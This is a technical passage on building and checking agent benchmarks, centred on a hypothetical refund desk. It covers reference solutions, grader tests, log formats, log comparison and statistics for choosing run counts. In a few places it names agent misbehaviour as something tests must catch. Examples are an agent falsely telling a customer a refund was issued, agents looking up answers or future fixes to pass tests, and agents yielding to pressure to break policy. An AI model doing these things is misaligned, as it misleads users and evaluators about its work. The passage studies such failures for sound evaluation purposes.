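A vote on whether a task is solvable, as in the ToolBench repair, is weaker evidence than a working solution. The evaluator should run the task's reference solution in the exact frozen environment and confirm that the grader passes it. The solution should use only information that an agent could obtain. At the refund desk, it should ask Dana for the order number rather than start from 1042, because otherwise it would pass even if her script left the number out. τ-bench's payment-card tasks have this kind of fault.

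Such faults can survive many rounds of correction. τ-bench's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), separated the information each simulated user has from the information it lacks, and reviewers simulated every task and refined the instructions. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, later added a broad set of fixes from the benchmark's users. In October 2026, Yano and colleagues still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks to be invalid.

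A reference solution that passed once may not pass again. When Zhang and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench's reference solutions in their own environment, 22 of 66 failed and 10 more produced no verdict. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of their 28 faulty tasks had broken since release because software packages, websites or other outside resources had changed. Reviews by language models often conflicted on which tasks had this fault, but rerunning the reference solutions exposed it.

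A return that goes through with one simulator may be impossible with another, so the evaluator should repeat the check after any change to the simulator, its prompt or settings, the stored responses, the simulated user or the grader. If the environment includes a simulator, the reference solution also needs many runs, as does the test for gaps in the specification. If the simulator wrongly refuses one refund in five, the solution would still pass five times in a row about a third of the time.

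The reference solution can also help set the limits. Where a time, memory or processor limit was too tight, Buchanan and colleagues raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the test needed.

A grader that passes everything would pass the reference solution too, so the evaluator also needs runs that should fail. Zhang and colleagues make these by removing a step from the reference solution or slightly changing a value, and they add harmless variations that should still pass. For the refund desk, the set could look like this:

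| Test run | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass |
| The same, with an extra `get_order` call | Pass |
| The agent does nothing | Fail |
| The agent tells Dana the refund has gone through but never issues it | Fail |
| The agent issues the refund and also sends its own email | Fail |
| Window closed: the agent reads the order and explains the refusal | Pass |
| Window closed: the agent refuses without reading the order or trying the refund | Fail |

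The evaluator then deletes one check from the grader at a time. If removing the check for extra emails changes no verdict, no run in the set was testing that check.

Tasks need a careful reading as well as automatic checks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of 580 customer-service tasks, replayed reference solutions and reviewed every task by hand. The review found 101 tasks that needed correction. A person also completed a selection of the tasks that every model had failed, which is good evidence that those tasks were hard rather than impossible.

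### Solutions nobody foresaw

Even carefully written criteria may exclude a valid solution that an agent finds. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one.

This can affect strong agents more than weak ones. On five Terminal-Bench tasks, pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50% after repairs, mostly to the tests, because the old tests had often rejected valid solutions. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents before and after all the repairs. The overall order changed little, but Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code climbed three places, while the two weakest agents' scores fell. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones, which weak agents rarely solve.

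Defining success by end states removes much of the problem, because the agent can reach them by any route. It probably wouldn't have helped with the flight booking, where the loophole seems to have led to an end state that nobody had listed. Someone has to review such a run and decide whether the policy, as written, allowed what the agent did. If the policy allowed it, the list of end states was incomplete.

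Reviewers should read some passing runs as well as the disputed failures, preferably without knowing which agent produced them. Zhang and colleagues found a grader that compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Nobody would dispute full marks, so reviewing only disputed failures would miss this error. In the set of graders that included this one, they identified 91 faults that made a grader too lenient and 29 that made one too strict, but they confirmed only some of these by running a counterexample. NIST found that its AI system for reviewing transcripts was better at spotting shortcuts and unintended solutions when it had the intended solution for comparison.

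As with a change to the specification, any correction has to apply to every agent. The evaluator can regrade the stored runs if only the test has changed, but has to run the agents again if the instruction has changed, because they might have acted differently under the new one. Buchanan and colleagues repaired the database task by adding the missing requirement to its instruction, so a failure under the old wording is weak evidence of how the agent would do under the new wording.

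## What to log and how to compare two logs

An evaluator can regrade a stored run, or find out why it failed, only if the log contains enough detail. A good test is whether a stranger, given two logs, can tell if the runs took place in the same environment, find where they diverged, and name the component that caused the difference.

A plain transcript fails this test. If a transcript from the refund desk ends with a refusal, the reader can't tell whether the refusal came from code, a stored response or a simulator's guess.

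### What to keep

| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Exact versions and settings of the agent, simulator, simulated user and grader | Ruling out a changed model, prompt or temperature |
| Hashes of the specification, starting state and cache | Checking quickly whether two runs began in the same environment |
| Every prompt and raw response, including the simulator's | Seeing what each model actually read and wrote |
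| Changes to the state after each call | Finding errors that the response hides, such as a confirmed refund that never reached the records |
| The source of each response: code, cache or fresh generation | Tracing a difference to one part of the environment |
| Errors and retries | Spotting runs in which a model had a second attempt |
| Stop reason | Telling an agent that finished from one that ran out of time |
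| The grader's evidence | Checking a verdict without repeating the run |

For a single call at the refund desk, the entry could look like this:

```
step:           3
call:           issue_refund(1042, 80)
state_before:   a41f
source:         simulator, fresh generation
prompt:         prompts/0003.txt
raw_response:   {"status": "error", "code": "window_closed"}
state_changes:  none
state_after:    a41f
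retries:        0
```

A provider can change the model behind a name, so the log should also include the dated version, the provider and the time of each call. The evaluator has to keep the specification files as well as their hashes, because hashes show that two specifications differ but not where.

The prompts matter because a model may not read the whole conversation. When a run gets long, an agent's software often replaces the earlier part with a summary, so two agents with the same visible history can be working from different text. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a research run in which the earlier part was replaced eight times.

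A simulator's failed attempts are worth logging even when the agent never sees them. If a program rejects the simulator's first response and accepts its second, the agent gets only the second. But a simulator that needs many retries is probably also making mistakes that the program misses.

### The case for reading logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026) that a pass or fail result alone is too little evidence for the conclusions people draw from it. They divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, such as its instructions, tools and the starting state. The execution is the loop of reasoning, calls and responses. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. They advise keeping the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading can vary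 too.

They trace each of these items to the benchmark, the agent's software or the model. This scheme has no separate category for simulators, so an evaluator who uses one has to remember to log its prompts and settings.

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs and compared what they found with reports from evaluation organisations. Some scores were too high because agents in a cybersecurity test found the answers in online write-ups, and agents repairing software looked up the future fix in the project's history. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and overly strict marking of numbers understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. Researchers also raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. In a table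 of scores, this fault in the environment would have looked like a lack of skill.

Their main case is the airline part of τ-bench, which they ran with 13 models. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be faulty:

- In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's own policy.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous. In one run the customer cancelled a flight instead of asking for a certificate.
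- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong. One reservation, for example, had a different date from the flight it referred to.

The measure was the share of tasks that an agent passes five times out of five. Agents averaged 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% over the 25 sound ones, so they must have averaged 1.6% on the 25 faulty ones.

The correction could hardly have lowered the score, however. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost no agent passed, and their rubric flagged a task only when a failed run looked like the benchmark's fault. This method finds tasks that are too strict but misses tasks that are too lenient, and the airline tasks include many that an agent can pass by doing nothing. The corrected 40.0% may therefore be too high.

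Reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty. *SABER* had separately flagged 24 of the same 50 tasks, and its judgments matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50. Language models flagged more tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 9 they considered sound. Both models found nearly all the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged faulty, so they seem useful for narrowing down what a person has to read. But the researchers had used the models' results before checking the tasks by hand, which may have increased the agreement.

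Logs can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which matters when choosing a model to handle refunds.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading the logs is necessary even when a benchmark is well specified, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. A simulator may also fail to follow a complete specification, and only the log can show whether it did.

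Other objections are that reading logs is costly and that models reading them make errors. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding a particular behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, which is plausible. They also claim that reading a few logs closely is more useful than additional runs, but they don't measure this. It probably depends on the question, since reading logs can explain a gap between two agents but can't make the error bars smaller.

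### What three formats record

Evaluators rarely need to design a log from scratch. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) stores what an agent did in a run. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log of a whole evaluation. Every Eval Ever is a shared format for results from many sources.

Of the three, only Inspect has a dedicated place for a simulator's settings. None has a field specifically for the application's hidden state, though Inspect's general store can hold it.

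| | ATIF | Inspect | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's calls and the responses | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Simulator's model and settings | No named field | Yes, if the simulator has a model role | No named field |
| Simulator's prompts | No named field | Yes, if it calls its model through Inspect | No named field |
| Application's hidden state | No named field | Only what the evaluator puts in the store | No named field |
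| Stop reason | No named field | Yes | Carried over from Inspect logs |
| Grader | No named field | Yes | Scores, and a judge model's name and prompt |

**ATIF** is a log format from Harbor, a framework for running agent tests. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* lists six agents, including Claude Code and Codex, for which Harbor produces these logs automatically. The Go Authors (2026), who maintain the programming language Go, have written out the whole format as code, which makes it easy to check for gaps. The format has fields for the agent's model, version, tools and reasoning, and for the probability of each token the agent wrote. A simulator's response would go in the field for observations, but the format has no named field for the model that wrote the response.

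Evaluators can put the missing details in free-form fields called `extra`, but another team's software won't be set up to read them. Harbor keeps the configuration, the result and the grader's files in a folder with the agent's log, according to Transluce, which makes a tool for reading logs. A team that shares only the ATIF file leaves all of these out. ATIF versions also differ. Harbor's guide gives 1.4 as the current version, while NVIDIA's *Constant ATIF_SCHEMA_VERSION* gives 1.7 for the files its own software writes.

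In Inspect, an evaluator can assign models to named roles, such as "simulator" or "customer". According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log stores each role's configuration, software package versions, limits, retried errors, and any use of a different model in place of the intended one. It also records the exact version of the evaluation's code and whether the code had uncommitted changes. Without a record of uncommitted changes, two runs could appear to use the same code when they didn't.

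UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* describes the entries for each step. An entry for a model call has the model's role, input, settings, output and number of retries. It also records whether the output came from Inspect's cache of model calls. An evaluator who builds a separate cache for tool responses has to log that cache's hits and misses.

Inspect's store can hold any data the evaluator wants to track. The log includes each change to the store and the store's contents at the end of the run. If the refund desk's orders and settings are in the store, the log contains the desk's full history, but if they are in a separate database, the log contains only what the tools returned.

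Some defaults also lose information. Inspect saves the raw requests and replies for only the first few calls to each model, plus any errors, unless the evaluator asks for all of them. It cuts the output of sandbox commands to 100 lines, so printing a large database into the log won't preserve all of it.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and a public collection of results for more than 22,000 models. Each record describes one model's results, who ran the test, the model's settings, and what the score means. An optional file covers the individual tasks. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format only partly supports evaluations with several agents. In July, the *Review summary* from EvalEval, the group that runs the project, still described support for several models as a plan. An evaluator can describe a simulator under "additional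 details", but this has the same drawback as ATIF's `extra`.

A program converts Inspect logs into this format. Batzner and colleagues say it carries over the limits, the sandbox settings and a judge model's name, but they don't mention the other model roles or the store. Conversion therefore probably drops the details that identify a simulated environment, so the original log is still worth publishing.

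A field in a format also doesn't help if nobody fills it in. Batzner and colleagues found that the company or service running the model was missing or unknown in 98% of the collected results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Both figures concern the tested model's settings, which are the most obvious ones to report.

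### Finding the first difference

Once the details are in the logs, comparing two runs is fairly mechanical:

1. **Compare the settings and hashes.** If the specification, starting state, cache, simulator or limits differ, the runs didn't share an environment, and any later difference may come from that.
2. **Line up the steps in order.** Until something differs, step 3 in one log corresponds to step 3 in the other.
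3. **Set aside differences in form,** such as 80 and 80.00, or two ways of asking for the order number.
4. **Stop at the first difference that remains,** and use what came before it to identify the cause.
5. **Test the explanation.** Restore the state just before that step, give one agent the response that the other received, and see what it does.

The cause depends on what was still the same:

| The same in both logs | First difference | Cause |
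|---|---|---|
| State and call | Response or new state | The environment |
| History | Agent's call or message | The agent |
| Conversation and script | Customer's message | The simulated user |
| Final state and messages | Verdict | The grader |

When the environment caused the difference, the source of each response helps identify why. If code returned different responses to the same call in the same logged state, the log must be missing part of the state, such as the clock or something in memory. If one response came from the cache and the other from the simulator, one run had a cache miss. If both came from the simulator, the reader should compare the two prompts. Identical prompts point to random sampling, varying arithmetic or a change in the model. Different prompts suggest that something earlier in the run influenced the response.

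The reader should then check both responses against the specification. If both are allowed, the specification has a gap. If one breaks a stated rule, the simulator made an error.

It's tempting to count all the differences between two logs, but most of those after the first are usually its consequences.

Ignoring differences in wording takes some judgement. Two agents almost never write the same sentence, so a strict comparison would show their histories differing from the first message. But wording can influence a simulator, as with the agent whose email mentioned a 30-day window. The reader should therefore list the ignored differences and recheck them if the simulator's prompts differ.

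Batzner and colleagues used a similar comparison to explain why scores change when someone repeats a test. They reran three models on 14 question-and-answer benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, the two sets of results had no questions in common because the same recipe picked different examples after the row order changed. On another, Pythia's official answers were blank and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored slightly higher. An average score would have hidden both causes. Batzner and colleagues add that when details of how a model ran are missing, a comparison can show a discrepancy without showing its cause.

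### Two logs from the refund desk

Suppose two agents work at the refund desk under the old specification, which gives no refund window. A simulator plays the desk, and the grader looks for an 80-dollar refund. The logs are invented:

| Step | Agent A's log | Agent B's log |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and hashes | Specification 5e20, starting state a41f, simulator at temperature 1, no cache | The same |
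| 1. Opening | Dana asks for a refund and gives her order number | The same |
| 2. `get_order(1042)` | Price 80.00, delivery on 1 March, today 20 March | The same |
| 3. `issue_refund(1042, 80)` | Refund R-1 issued, within the 30-day window | Refund refused, 14-day window closed on 15 March |
| 4. Next action | Tells Dana that the refund has gone through | Calls `issue_refund(1042, 40)`, which the desk refuses |
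| 5. End | Dana leaves | Tells Dana it can't help, and Dana leaves |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

This looks like a difference in skill. Agent A finishes with two calls, while Agent B tries to give Dana half her money without asking her and ends with nothing. Someone who read only the verdicts and the last few steps would probably choose Agent A.

But the first difference is the desk's response in step 3. Both agents had the same order record and made the same call, and the simulator received the same prompt in both runs. Nineteen days had passed since delivery, which is inside a 30-day window but outside a 14-day one. The specification allows either window, and the simulator used a different one in each run.

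Agent B's attempt at a partial refund may still be a fault. These logs can't show whether Agent A would have done better, because Agent A never received a refusal. To find out, the evaluator can restore the state before step 3 and swap the responses. If Agent B then issues the refund and tells Dana, and Agent A also tries to refund 40 dollars after the refusal, the original runs give no reason to prefer either agent. A single swap isn't conclusive, because agents also vary from run to run, but it's better evidence than the two verdicts. The evaluator should also add the window to the specification and run both agents again.

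In another pair of runs, the desk is written in code, the date is 20 April, and the 30-day window has closed. Both agents know the rules and read order 1042. The responses they receive match, and so do the state hashes. Agent A then tells Dana that she is too late, while Agent B tells her that her refund is on its way but never requests one. Since both agents had the same information, this difference comes from the agents.

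Logging state changes is essential for catching a simulator that confirms a refund without recording it. Suppose both agents receive "Refund R-1 issued" and tell Dana, but one passes and the other fails. If the logs omit state changes, the two runs match and a reader would suspect the grader. The state changes show that only one order has 80.00 refunded, so the simulator caused the failure.

### Privacy, cost and hidden reasoning

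Complete logs can contain customer records, passwords and private files. One remedy is to store a hash in place of each value. Instructor PHP's *Eval traces and artifacts*, part of a programming library's manual, describes a "safe" setting that replaces tools' inputs and results with a hash, a size and an outline of their structure. A reader can still find the first difference between two logs, because different responses have different hashes, but can't see that it concerns the refund window.

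Hashing also protects short values poorly. If a log stores a number of days as a hash, anyone can hash every number from 1 to 365 and look for the match. For a test environment, it's simpler to invent all the customers, as with Dana, so the evaluator can publish everything. When that isn't possible, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing names and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the logs. Controlled access also helps keep test solutions out of future training data.

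Logs of long runs take a lot of time to read. The research run that Pilditch and colleagues describe produced almost 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the tokens. Their software, Transect, uses language models to label what the agents were doing and links each label to its place in the log so a person can check it.

Those labels need their own log. Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping the original transcripts, the selection of runs, the judge models' settings, any custom code and the results. Another team can then re-examine the stored labels, although running the judges again may produce different ones. Pilditch and colleagues also caution that judges can agree with each other and still be wrong.

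Finding the first difference is much faster than reading a whole run. A program can compare the hashes in two logs until it finds a mismatch, and a person then reads only the few steps around it. Steps from sub-agents that work in parallel can appear in a different order each time, so the program should line up each sub-agent's steps separately.

Many providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or nothing at all, so the log can show that an agent made a different call but not why. Hidden reasoning in a simulator can also undermine the comparison between runs. If the interface keeps reasoning between turns, the simulator could choose a refund window there, and two runs with identical visible prompts could have different windows. An evaluator can avoid this by using an open-weight simulator and storing its reasoning, or by keeping every fact that affects the outcome in a program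 outside the model.

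## Separating the environment's noise from the agent's and choosing the number of runs

Comparing two logs can explain why one run passed and another failed, but showing that one agent is better than another takes many runs. The number needed depends on how much the results vary and on whether the environment or the agents cause the variation.

Under the refund desk's old specification, a simulator makes up the date and the refund window, and the grader looks for an 80-dollar refund. Suppose, using invented figures, that a refund is possible in 70% of worlds, and that in those worlds agent A succeeds 90% of the time and agent B 80%. Neither can succeed in the remaining worlds, so A's pass rate is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% and B's is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

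### Splitting the variance

Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The *variance* of a score is its average squared distance from the mean, and for a pass-or-fail score with pass rate p it equals p × (1 − p). If p(w) is the agent's chance of passing in world w, the *law of total variance* splits this into two parts:

variance of the score = variance of p(w) + average of p(w) × (1 − p(w))

The variance of p(w) is the variance between worlds, which arises because some worlds are harder than others. The average of p(w) × (1 − p(w)) is the variance within a world, which arises because the same agent can pass and then fail in identical conditions.

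For agent A, the variance within a world is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 where a refund is possible and zero elsewhere, so it averages 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063 across worlds. The total variance is 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233, which leaves 0.170 between worlds.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between worlds | 0.170 | 0.134 |
| Variance within a world | 0.063 | 0.112 |
| Total | 0.233 | 0.246 |

Almost three-quarters of the variance in A's score therefore comes from details the simulator made up. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance the same way for ordinary benchmarks, with questions in place of worlds.

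### Measuring each part

Three designs measure the parts separately:

| Design | What the spread of results includes |
|---|---|
| Repeat the agent in one frozen world | The agent's noise, the grader's, and any noise left in the environment |
| Run the agent in many worlds | All of that, plus the differences between worlds |
| Grade the same logs several times | The grader's noise only |

An evaluator can combine the first two by running the agent twice in each world. Two runs in the same world disagree with probability 2 × p(w) × (1 − p(w)), so half the share of pairs that disagree estimates the average variance within a world. If agent A runs twice in each of 200 worlds and 25 pairs disagree, the estimate is 0.125 / 2, or about 0.063. Subtracting this from the total variance gives an estimate of the variance between worlds.

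The same method works for the grader. When each log is graded twice, half the share of logs with differing verdicts is the grader's contribution to the variance within a world. If a simulator still writes some responses, sending it the same recorded calls again shows how much noise it adds.

*MM-ToolSandBox*, a test of agents that use tools and images, measures the noise of complete runs separately from the noise of grading. It repeats the complete runs three times, each time with a new environment, simulated user and agent, and has the judge model score one fixed set of runs three times to measure the grading noise.

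| Agent | Standard deviation over complete runs | Standard deviation over gradings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

The noise from grading and the noise across complete runs are both small compared with the gaps between strong and weak agents in this benchmark. The grader also scores every complete run, so scores should vary at least as much across complete runs as they do from grading alone, but for Kimi they vary less. Three repeats are too few to separate the two kinds of noise, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Each complete run also renewed the environment, the user and the agent together, so we can't tell which of the three varied.

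### How much agents vary in a steady environment

Agents' results vary between runs even when no language model simulates the environment. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks graded by automated tests. They ran each model with two agent programs at two temperatures, and repeated every combination ten times on each task, for 60,000 runs in total.

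The gap between the best and worst of the ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across combinations, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two passes by the same agent differ by more than 3 points about 16% of the time, so a 3-point improvement between single passes is weak evidence that a new version is better.

Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread for any model, but it did change what the test measured. One model's pass rate with one of the programs fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason. Lowering it can also turn variance that repeated runs would average out into variance that they can't. Suppose a model's chances of getting true-or-false questions right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model either always passes or always fails each question,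 and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that most of the runs they compared diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example at temperature zero, two runs were identical for 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

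In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, the study with deterministic tools, six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, pairs of runs scored 0.87 for the order of their tool calls but only 0.69 for the arguments in those calls. Of the runs that diverged, 60% did so in the first two steps. Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered the agreement on arguments from 0.72 to 0.52.

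Varying the arguments had no clear effect on whether agents succeeded, but varying the tool order did seem to matter. The half of the model and task combinations with more consistent tool order succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the other half. This link is partly due to the grading, which required certain tools. When a simulator has to invent missing facts, though, even harmless variation in the arguments can produce different environments.

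The noise can also come from half of the tasks or fewer. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five repeats of one coding agent on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Extra runs are most informative on scenarios with mixed results.

### One task, repeated 52 times

A team choosing an agent for its own work may have only one task to test it on. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each finished program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw.

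One study ran three agents with two models each, 52 times per pairing, keeping the data, instructions, computing budget and type of machine the same. The six pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107. In a comparison of two agents on the same model with three runs each, the worse agent would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the pair.

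Very little of this spread was grading noise, since retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002 in the cases checked. However, the models ran on outside servers, so some of the spread may come from changes that a provider made between runs.

To estimate how many runs each agent needs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a common approximation:

runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (gap)²

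For the widest gaps observed between agents on the same model, the formula gives 39 runs per agent with one model and 113 with another. Choosing these gaps after seeing the results gives smaller counts than a fair plan would. It is better to decide in advance on the smallest gap that would change the team's choice, and use that in the formula.

Replacing the model with a larger one had a clearer effect, a gain of 0.0091, which was 7.1 times its standard error. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an average, or of a difference between averages. If each model were run only once, the smaller one would still do better 28% of the time.

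### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) sums up the variance split in one number:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within a task)

An ICC near 1 means that an agent nearly always gets the same result when it repeats a task, so the variation comes from some tasks being harder than others. An ICC near 0 means that nearly all the variation is between repeats of the same task. At the refund desk, where worlds take the place of tasks, agent A's ICC is 0.170 / 0.233 = 0.73, and agent B's is 0.55.

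In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how consistent agents' results were across 64 attempts per question on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions need reasoning and tools, and FRAMES's need information from several documents. The estimates of consistency settled after 8 to 16 attempts on GAIA's easier questions but took about 32 on its hardest.

On the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues report an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30 for GPT-4o, and 44.2% and 0.63 for GPT-5. From these figures, the variance within a question works out at about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from attempt to attempt, although the paper concludes that GPT-5 was more consistent. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it could answer some of the questions and not others, whereas GPT-4o failed nearly all of them.

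The ICC therefore depends on both the agent and the set of tasks. If the shop rewrites its specification so that a refund is possible in every world, agent A passes 90% of the time everywhere and its ICC drops to zero, although the agent hasn't changed. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the variance within a question beside the ICC, which prevents readers from attributing the drop to the agent.

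Researchers also use the ICC to ask whether a test can tell agents apart. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares the variance between different agent set-ups with the variance between repeats of the same set-up. The ICC is then the reliability of a single run, and the reliability of an average over n runs is

reliability = variance between set-ups / (variance between set-ups + variance between repeats / n)

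Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes four runs if a single run has a reliability of 0.5, and 16 if a single run has a reliability of 0.2.

### More worlds or more runs in each

When an agent runs T times in each of n worlds, the variance of its average score is

variance between worlds / n + variance within a world / (n × T)

Repeats in the same world reduce only the second term. With 100 runs to spend on agent A, the choice makes a large difference:

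| Worlds | Runs in each | Standard error of A's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 50 | 2 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 10 | 13.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | 41.3 points |

For a fixed number of runs, running the agent once in each of many worlds gives the most precise score. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same result for reworded programming tasks, and runs the agent once on each of 20 variants. An evaluator still needs to repeat some runs in the same world to measure how much of the noise comes from the environment and how much from the agent.

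A common mistake is to treat all 100 runs as independent, which gives about 4.8 points in the second and third rows as well as the first. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this by grouping repeats of the same item. Related questions cause the same problem in ordinary benchmarks. On one reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

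### Giving both agents the same worlds

In a *paired* comparison, both agents run in the same worlds and the evaluator compares their results world by world. Worlds where no refund is possible then cancel out, because both agents fail in them. Without pairing, one agent may draw more of these worlds than the other.

For one run by each agent, the variance of the difference in scores is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

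The *covariance* measures how much the two results rise and fall together. In separate worlds it is zero. In shared worlds, both agents pass with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504, assuming their luck within a world is independent. If their results were unrelated, that probability would be 0.63 × 0.56 = 0.3528. The covariance is the difference, 0.1512.

The next step is to choose the chance of missing a real difference. Tests at the 5% level call a difference real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that mark (80% *power*), the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by the number of runs, so

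runs per agent = variance of one difference × (2.8 / gap)²

The gap here is 63% − 56% = 0.07, and (2.8 / 0.07)² = 1,600.

| Step | Separate worlds | Shared worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A: 0.63 × 0.37 | 0.2331 | 0.2331 |
| Variance of B: 0.56 × 0.44 | 0.2464 | 0.2464 |
| Subtract 2 × covariance | 0 | 0.3024 |
| Variance of one difference | 0.4795 | 0.1771 |
| Multiply by 1,600 | about 767 runs per agent | about 283 runs per agent |

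Pairing reduces the number of runs by almost two-thirds. (The factor of 16 in the earlier approximation comes from the same calculation, since two agents with equal variance give 2 × 2.8², or about 16.) Halving the gap would roughly quadruple both run counts.

Runs where a refund is impossible are still wasted. If the shop's date and refund window are specified so that a refund is always possible, the gap between the agents grows to 10 percentage points. The variance of one difference is then 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and about 196 runs per agent are enough.

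Pairing also makes repeats more useful. Of the remaining variance of 0.1771, only 0.0021 comes from differences between worlds, and the other 0.175 is the agents' own noise, which repeats reduce. With ten runs per agent in each world, about 32 shared worlds would be enough, or 320 runs per agent. This is worthwhile if building and checking a world costs more than running the agents, although the formula is less accurate with so few worlds.

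Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern across many real benchmarks. After pairing, the noise from models' varying answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be clear. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

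In the run counts that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend, each "run" is a pass over all 500 repair tasks. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, or 4,500 attempts, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs. These figures don't account for the choice of tasks, so they apply only to testing whether an agent is better on those 500.

### Pairing needs the facts first

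Two agents can share a world only if its facts are set before either agent starts. Otherwise, a simulator may generate different facts for each.

Giving both runs the same random seed doesn't solve this. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026), a paper on simulations of populations, explains why by comparing scenarios with and without a vaccine. Both scenarios start from the same sequence of random numbers, but once the vaccine changes who gets infected, later events such as recovery times get different numbers in each. The remedy is to tie each random number to a particular event, as the refund desk's specification ties payment failures to the order.

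Pairing also helps only if the agents tend to do badly in the same worlds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found that it gives no advantage when the agents' results under the same seed are unrelated. If one agent did well mainly where the other did badly, pairing would increase the variance.

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) used pairing in a study of ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule from examples. The researchers stored programs that a model had written to solve the puzzles, then compared two methods that started from the same stored programs. One submitted the programs unchanged, while the other first improved them with an evolutionary search, which makes many small changes and keeps the ones that help. The stored programs were the shared world in this comparison, though no application was involved.

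The search method's results had a standard deviation of 2.24 puzzles across three different sets of stored programs, but only 0.19 across four repeats on one frozen set. An error bar from the frozen set would therefore have been about twelve times too small for a claim about the method in general.

When both methods started from the same two programs per puzzle, the search solved 10.0, 6.5 and 11.2 more puzzles in the three sets, an average of 9.2 with a standard error of 1.4. The researchers say that pairing cancels the variance between sets, but it can't have cancelled all of it, since the three differences still have a standard deviation of about 2.4. With a newer model the differences varied much less, averaging 8.2 with a standard error of 0.24.

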